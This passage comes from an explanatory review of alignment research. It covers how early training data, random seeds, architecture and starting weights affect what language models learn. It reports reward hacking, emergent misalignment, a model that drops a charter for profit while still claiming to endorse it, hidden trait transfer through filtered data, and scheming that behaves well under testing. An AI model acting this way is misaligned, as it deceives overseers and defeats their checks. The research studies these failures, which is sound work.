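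This is the cleanest comparison of early and late data so far, because the two networks learned from the same words, but it has several limits. The learning rate falls during the final stage of pretraining, so each late comment may have changed the weights less. The models were too small to discuss dilemmas sensibly, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each option. The advantage in the dilemmas also appeared only when post-training used answers written in the same style as the comments. However, this advantage was only about 4 points in a smaller network trained on less text, so it may be larger still in commercial models.

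Starting safety training as early as possible isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless text and began adding refusals and harmful text rewritten with warnings at different points. In ordinary use, the base models that began this material 20% or 60% of the way through complied least with harmful requests, and those that never received it complied most. Starting at the beginning worked best when the researchers used a search method that steers a model away from text it recognises as unsafe. Models that started earlier also received more safety material in total, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

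These studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. None of them found a point after which alignment data stopped working, so the comparison with critical periods is loose at best.

### When later examples leave the motive open

Early data may matter most when later data is consistent with several motives. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents about a set of intended values before fine-tuning them (*Model Spec Midtraining*, Anthropic research blog, May 2026). Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen earlier.

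*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this effect is. In its invented world, a model chooses ships for trading voyages. Some models first learned from documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others from documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then imitated 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. Finally, they faced cases in which the two conflicted.

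When all the examples were ambiguous, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. The earlier documents had determined which motive each model followed. The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that clearly favoured the other motive, and the rates fell to 13% for the charter model and 46% for the profit model.

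The odds calculation for the truth rule and the rater rule predicts this pattern. Here the bias came from 190 million tokens of earlier text, and a few informative examples still overcame it. Early data and bias therefore matter most for situations missing from later training data, either because nobody thinks to include them or because no human knows the right answer.

Even there, the early documents had a limited effect. The charter had seven rules, and in a separate experiment the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. In the largest model, compliance with the other two rose from 19% without the charter documents to 53% with them. In a smaller model, it rose from 26% to 37%. The benefit shrank when the documents described those two rules without demonstrating them.

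After the 164 conflicting examples, the charter model chose the profitable ship, though it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. It had lost most of the value but kept its knowledge of the charter, so asking the models about their motives would not have revealed the change.

### How easily further training undoes alignment

Some researchers think post-trained models keep a tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour, which *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls elasticity. In its experiments, moving a model back toward an earlier stage of training produced lower error than moving it forward to a later one. The explanation, as summarised in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), is that pretraining text vastly outweighs alignment data and so influences the model much more strongly. The theory also predicts, and experiments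 have found, that models with more alignment training deteriorate faster under harmful fine-tuning.

The comparison between moving a model back to earlier training data and moving it forward to new data is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the model moving back has already trained on its data. Adult owls can also relearn a map of sound that they acquired when young, but this doesn't prove that they tend to revert to it. The faster deterioration of heavily aligned models is better evidence of such a tendency, although those models also have more alignment to lose.

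Harmless training can weaken alignment too. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. Compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the models with early comments were not clearly protected. Every model also got worse on moral dilemmas, though the models with early comments kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought compliance back to about 2%.

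Emergent misalignment seems just as easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, which removed almost all the misalignment. The same amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that such recoveries can be misleading. In its experiments, a few good examples also appeared to realign a model at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

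Developers would prefer to prevent the spread, but early documents have not yet achieved that. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it. The researchers trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to expose such flaws, and therefore as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped the model would then learn to exploit the flaws without behaving badly in other ways, but the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their stories of well-behaved AI did not prevent it either.

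## Changing the network while the training data stay the same

To measure how a network itself affects its behavior, researchers have to keep the training data fixed and change the architecture, the starting weights, the learning rule or the random seed. The seed is a number that determines every random choice in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Experiments that change the network are rarer than those that change the data, and few measure alignment properties.

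### One hundred copies of the same model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained transformer, 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer that outputs the judgment.

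On new sentence pairs of the usual kind, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. But a rule based on grammar and a simpler shortcut both fit the training examples fairly well. Under the shortcut, a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

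The copies that did well on such pairs had learned a different solution from the rest. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later analysis in which the two groups lay in separate basins (regions of weight settings where error is low), with higher error between them. A copy could not have shifted gradually from using the shortcut to using grammar without getting worse at its task on the way.

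McCoy and colleagues conclude that the network's bias was too weak to favour one solution over others that fitted equally well, so chance determined which one it learned. They cite earlier work in which researchers trained six kinds of network 100 times each on data that fitted two rules. Some kinds learned the same rule nearly every time, while for others the rule varied between runs. The architecture can therefore determine how much chance affects the way a network generalises.

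The seed affects the order of the training data as well as the network. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six copies of a speech-recognition model began with identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and which units were randomly switched off during training. Their error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on familiar kinds of recording and by 8.57 points on an unfamiliar collection. The copy that did best on the familiar kinds did worst on the unfamiliar collection.

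### Seeds and alignment properties

The seed has had smaller effects in the few tests that concern alignment. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes training a model three times to answer in a certain style. As a side effect, stereotyped answers became more common each time, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest and was the only one that was statistically clear. Rerunning the test on one of the trained copies changed its score by about 0.01 points, far too little to explain the spread.

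In an informal check on emergent misalignment, one researcher fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model three times each with different random seeds, then listed the 200 internal features that stood out most in each run. The three Llama runs shared 145 of these features, and the three Qwen runs shared 158. So the seed changed some details, but training altered each model in much the same way every time.

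Larger models may depend less on the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in seed. The models became alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly became more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. But the measure is an average over ordinary text, which can hide differences. The BERT copies also looked alike until someone tested them on the sentences that separated the two rules. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones.

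### Changing the learning rule

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested 29 learning rate schedules, looking for one that would prevent emergent misalignment. Some seemed to produce better-behaved models at first, but the advantage shrank steadily as the researchers asked the models more questions, as it would if it were due to chance.

Replacing the learning rule can change a network more than changing the schedule does. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial forecasting, where the data are very noisy, networks trained with different learning rules learned different functions even though their errors were statistically indistinguishable. It is unknown whether this also happens with honesty or sycophancy, and developers who compared learning rules only by their error would not notice if it did.

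### Starting weights with different histories

Models with different pretraining can learn different values from the same fine-tuning data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

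One developer built two reward models from the same preference data, one on Google's Gemma and one on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement and ability higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The base models' word probabilities already showed the same split. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted.

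The preference data therefore did not fully determine what the reward models favoured. Llama and Gemma are both transformers but learned from different pretraining text, so the text seems a likelier cause of the difference than architecture. The result still complicates the idea that people's rankings supply a model's values, because the network already has a bias before it is trained on them.

Emergent misalignment also depends on the starting weights. In the FAR.AI talk *Emergent Misalignment*, the speaker reports that base models fine-tuned on insecure code became more misaligned than post-trained ones, when the questions were in a format that got base models to answer. The effect therefore doesn't require preference training. Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores afterward,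 so they could partly predict which questions would draw bad answers.

### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, which is some of the strongest evidence that different networks can learn different things from the same data. Their experiment had four steps.

1. Train a model, the teacher, to have a trait, such as a preference for owls.
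2. Have the teacher write sequences of numbers, and filter out anything that refers to the trait.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student also came to prefer owls, but mainly when it shared a base model with the teacher. Evans told Qureshi (2026) that the numbers seem to carry a "fingerprint" of the particular model that generated them.

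An invented network with only two weights, a and b, shows how this could work. Both weights start at 0. The network's output when it writes numbers is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Training the teacher to like owls raises b to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student starts from the same weights and is trained only to match that number output. Because both weights affect the output equally, gradient descent raises them equally, whichever one the teacher changed, and the student matches the output when each reaches 0.5. The student now likes owls half as much as the teacher does, though its training data contained nothing about owls.

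If a second student's number output is a − b, gradient descent raises it to 1 by moving a up to 0.5 and b down to −0.5, so this student comes to dislike owls. Real networks can differ in this way because the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of all the others.

In the general case, let d be the list of small weight changes that gave the teacher its trait, and let g list how much each weight affects a given numerical output. The teacher's output has shifted by g·d, the sum of each change times its effect. A student with the same starting weights takes a step proportional to (g·d) × g. The part of that step along d is proportional to (g·d)², which can't be negative, so the student moves either toward the teacher or at right angles to d. For a student with different starting weights, g is a different list, and the step can point either way. The argument is exact only for very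 small changes.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which shared properties matter, using base models small enough to train in many versions. The Pythia models in the table have 160 million weights and the OLMo models about a billion. The control students were trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The last column gives the rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal.

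| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 points |
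| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is by far the strongest within a single model, but no shared property is necessary. Sharing the weights from before pretraining helped in Pythia, while sharing the pretraining text helped slightly more in OLMo. The medians leave out the students that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the effect in the weaker cases.

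Other researchers found no transfer between different models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that liked dogs chose dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. When Qwen was the teacher and OLMo the student, the rate went from 11.9% to 13.2%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared starting weights, because student and teacher need the same internal structures linking a preference to a pattern of numbers. Tang and colleagues' results count against this requirement, but most of the effects they found, across thousands of training runs with varied settings, were small enough that a single test could easily miss them.

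Some of the signal that crosses between small models may simply be how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with a random draw that preserved only these frequencies. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect within a model survived, but in OLMo only 5% to 36% did. Earlier teams found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models.

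The same team also took students from different points in one model's pretraining and trained them on numbers from the same teacher. Students from later points generally acquired more of the preference. The architecture and the numbers were the same, so only the state of the weights can explain the difference. Subliminal learning is therefore evidence that what a model learns depends on its weights as well as its fine-tuning data, though those weights are themselves mostly a product of earlier training. This is also a practical problem because companies often train cheaper models on the output of larger ones, and Evans warns that an unwanted trait could pass through a filter and appear in one student but not another.

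### Transformers compared with other designs

A state-space model reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer uses attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested whether the two designs represent harmful requests in the same way. They matched the internal activity of a Llama transformer to that of Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, using a rotation, which turns a space without reshaping it. A detector of harmful requests trained on the transformer then worked almost as well in Falcon-Mamba as the model's own detector. On a kind of request that neither detector was trained on, the transferred detector scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The transferred detector failed when they fitted the rotation to mismatched requests. The direction in the transformer's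 activity that controls refusal also affected refusal in Falcon-Mamba.

The companies that built these models used different training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate architecture. But the models share a representation of harm despite differing in both data and architecture, which suggests that neither matters much for representing harm. The experiment doesn't show whether the two designs refuse equally often, or whether they would generalize the same way from ambiguous training examples.

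Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, applied three post-training methods to Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Training on examples that reason about safety changed the internal workings of refusal in a similar way in all three. The models still differed in their internal structure and in how reliably the researchers could steer refusal, and the researchers attribute these differences to architecture. But all three are transformers, and they were pretrained on different text, which could also explain the differences.

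A closer comparison is between ordinary, or dense, models, which use all their weights for every token, and mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four pairs of dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same mathematics problems, then measured how often they gave harmful answers to harmful requests. After training on school word problems, the rate rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points in the dense models and 3.6 points in the mixture-of-experts models. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are less vulnerable.

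Their other results weaken that conclusion. When the reasoning in the training solutions contained shortcuts, the rate rose by 12.9 points in the dense models and 16.8 points in the mixture-of-experts ones. The reversal comes from one model, Mixtral, whose rate rose by 36 points, against 7.7 for its dense partner. Without that pair, the mixture-of-experts models did better on both kinds of data. But the reversal is weak evidence because it depends on one pair out of four, and the models in each pair also differ in size and, in some cases, in pretraining.

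In January 2026, two researchers at a hackathon tested Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has a more unusual design that combines state-space layers, attention and a mixture of experts. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a set like the one that had misaligned GPT-4o, and the share of misaligned answers never exceeded 0.6%. They suggested that the design might stop what the model learns about code from affecting the rest of its behaviour. But insecure code didn't misalign the dense 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model either, although bad medical advice did. The hackathon team did only one training run per condition and tested only code, so bad medical advice might have misaligned Nemotron too.

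Diffusion language models differ even more from ordinary ones. They start with a fully masked passage and fill it in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares one model of each kind, trained on the same data with the same amount of compute. This is the right design for testing whether architecture affects values, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for honesty, refusal or emergent misalignment. A convincing one would give both models the same post-training, include examples that fit either of two motives, and repeat everything with several random seeds so that chance differences between runs aren't mistaken for an effect of architecture.

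### How a less accurate solution can win

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on their training data and still work differently inside, as the BERT copies did. It adds that training may even favour a solution for its simplicity when another fits the data slightly better.

Their argument comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to explain how models such as neural networks generalise. The theory mostly describes Bayesian learning, which gives each region of possible weight settings a probability in light of the data. For large amounts of data, a region's cost is approximately

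cost = n × error + λ × log n

where n is the number of examples, error is the average error per example, and λ measures how complex the solution is. A simple solution has a low λ because many nearby weight settings work about equally well. The region with the lower cost is more probable.

In an invented example, a simple rule has an error of 0.21 and a λ of 10, while the intended rule has an error of 0.20 and a λ of 20.

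| Examples | Cost of the simple rule | Cost of the intended rule | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 279 | 338 | Simple |
| 9,118 | 2,006 | 2,006 | Neither |
| 20,000 | 4,299 | 4,198 | Intended |

With enough data, the intended rule beats the simple one, because n grows faster than log n. The amount needed depends on how often the two rules disagree. If they disagree very rarely, the difference in error is tiny, and the simple rule can keep its advantage through an enormous amount of training.

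Under this theory's formula, when two rules have equal error, more data of the same sort makes the simpler one increasingly probable. In the earlier example of the truth rule and the rater rule, more ambiguous examples left the odds unchanged. The odds shift in this theory because each rule corresponds to a region of weight settings, and fitting more data requires greater precision, which shrinks the more complex rule's region faster. Collecting more ambiguous data could therefore make matters worse if the unwanted rule is the simpler one.

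Networks learn by gradient descent, not by calculating these probabilities, so the theory may not apply to them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on small transformers that fits the theory, in which training first approached a simple, general solution and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the data. They don't estimate λ for honesty or any other value in a large model.

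### Whether simplicity favours good values

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the preference for simplicity to work against alignment. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that gives the right answer in most training examples could be much simpler than the values themselves. The researchers also worry that a model might learn to pursue intermediate goals that are useful for almost any final goal, because pursuing them is a simple pattern that is common in the world.

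Others think simplicity explains why models adopt consistent characters. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* reports the hypothesis that "I'm a broadly unsafe AI" is a more natural rule for a model than being safe everywhere except in code. Evans similarly argues in his interview with Qureshi that an assistant that sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very odd character, and that pretraining text contains few like it.

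That reasoning could also favour good values. If exceptions add complexity, an assistant that is always honest should be simpler than one that lies when it can get away with it. Evans expects training on a narrow kind of good behaviour to spread, but he points out that this helps developers less than the spread of bad behaviour harms them. Developers want a particular and very reliable form of good conduct, whereas there are many ways to be bad. A model could adopt a simple, generally decent character and still get wrong the details its developers care about.

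Much of this disagreement depends on what simplicity is measured against. Honesty is extremely complicated relative to a network with random weights. A pretrained model that already represents whether statements are true might need only a small change to become honest. But the same model probably also represents what people believe, so it might also need only a small change to tell them what they want to hear. Which rule is simpler depends on the model's weights, and therefore largely on the text it was trained on, so nobody can settle the question by comparing the two rules in English.

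### From low-level bias to scheming

Scheming means pretending to share the developers' goals in order to pursue different ones later. In an online discussion of how to steer what models learn, one reader doubted that much could be learned about scheming from research on inductive bias, because the term usually refers to much lower-level preferences. The researcher who started the discussion agreed and said they try to avoid the term for that reason. They proposed studying high-level tendencies directly, for instance when a disposition survives further training and when a model learns a general policy instead of a specific one.

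The doubt is reasonable, because you can't tell from a preference for smooth or simple functions whether a model will be loyal. Loyalty depends on concepts that the model acquires during training. But a low-level bias could still influence the outcome, even if nobody can predict the outcome from it. McCoy and colleagues couldn't have worked out from BERT's design which copies would use grammar. They found out by testing the copies on sentences where the two rules gave different answers.

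A similar test can separate some motives, as when models that picked trading ships had to choose between the charter and profit. Designing one for scheming is harder, because a scheming model would behave well in any situation that looked like a test.
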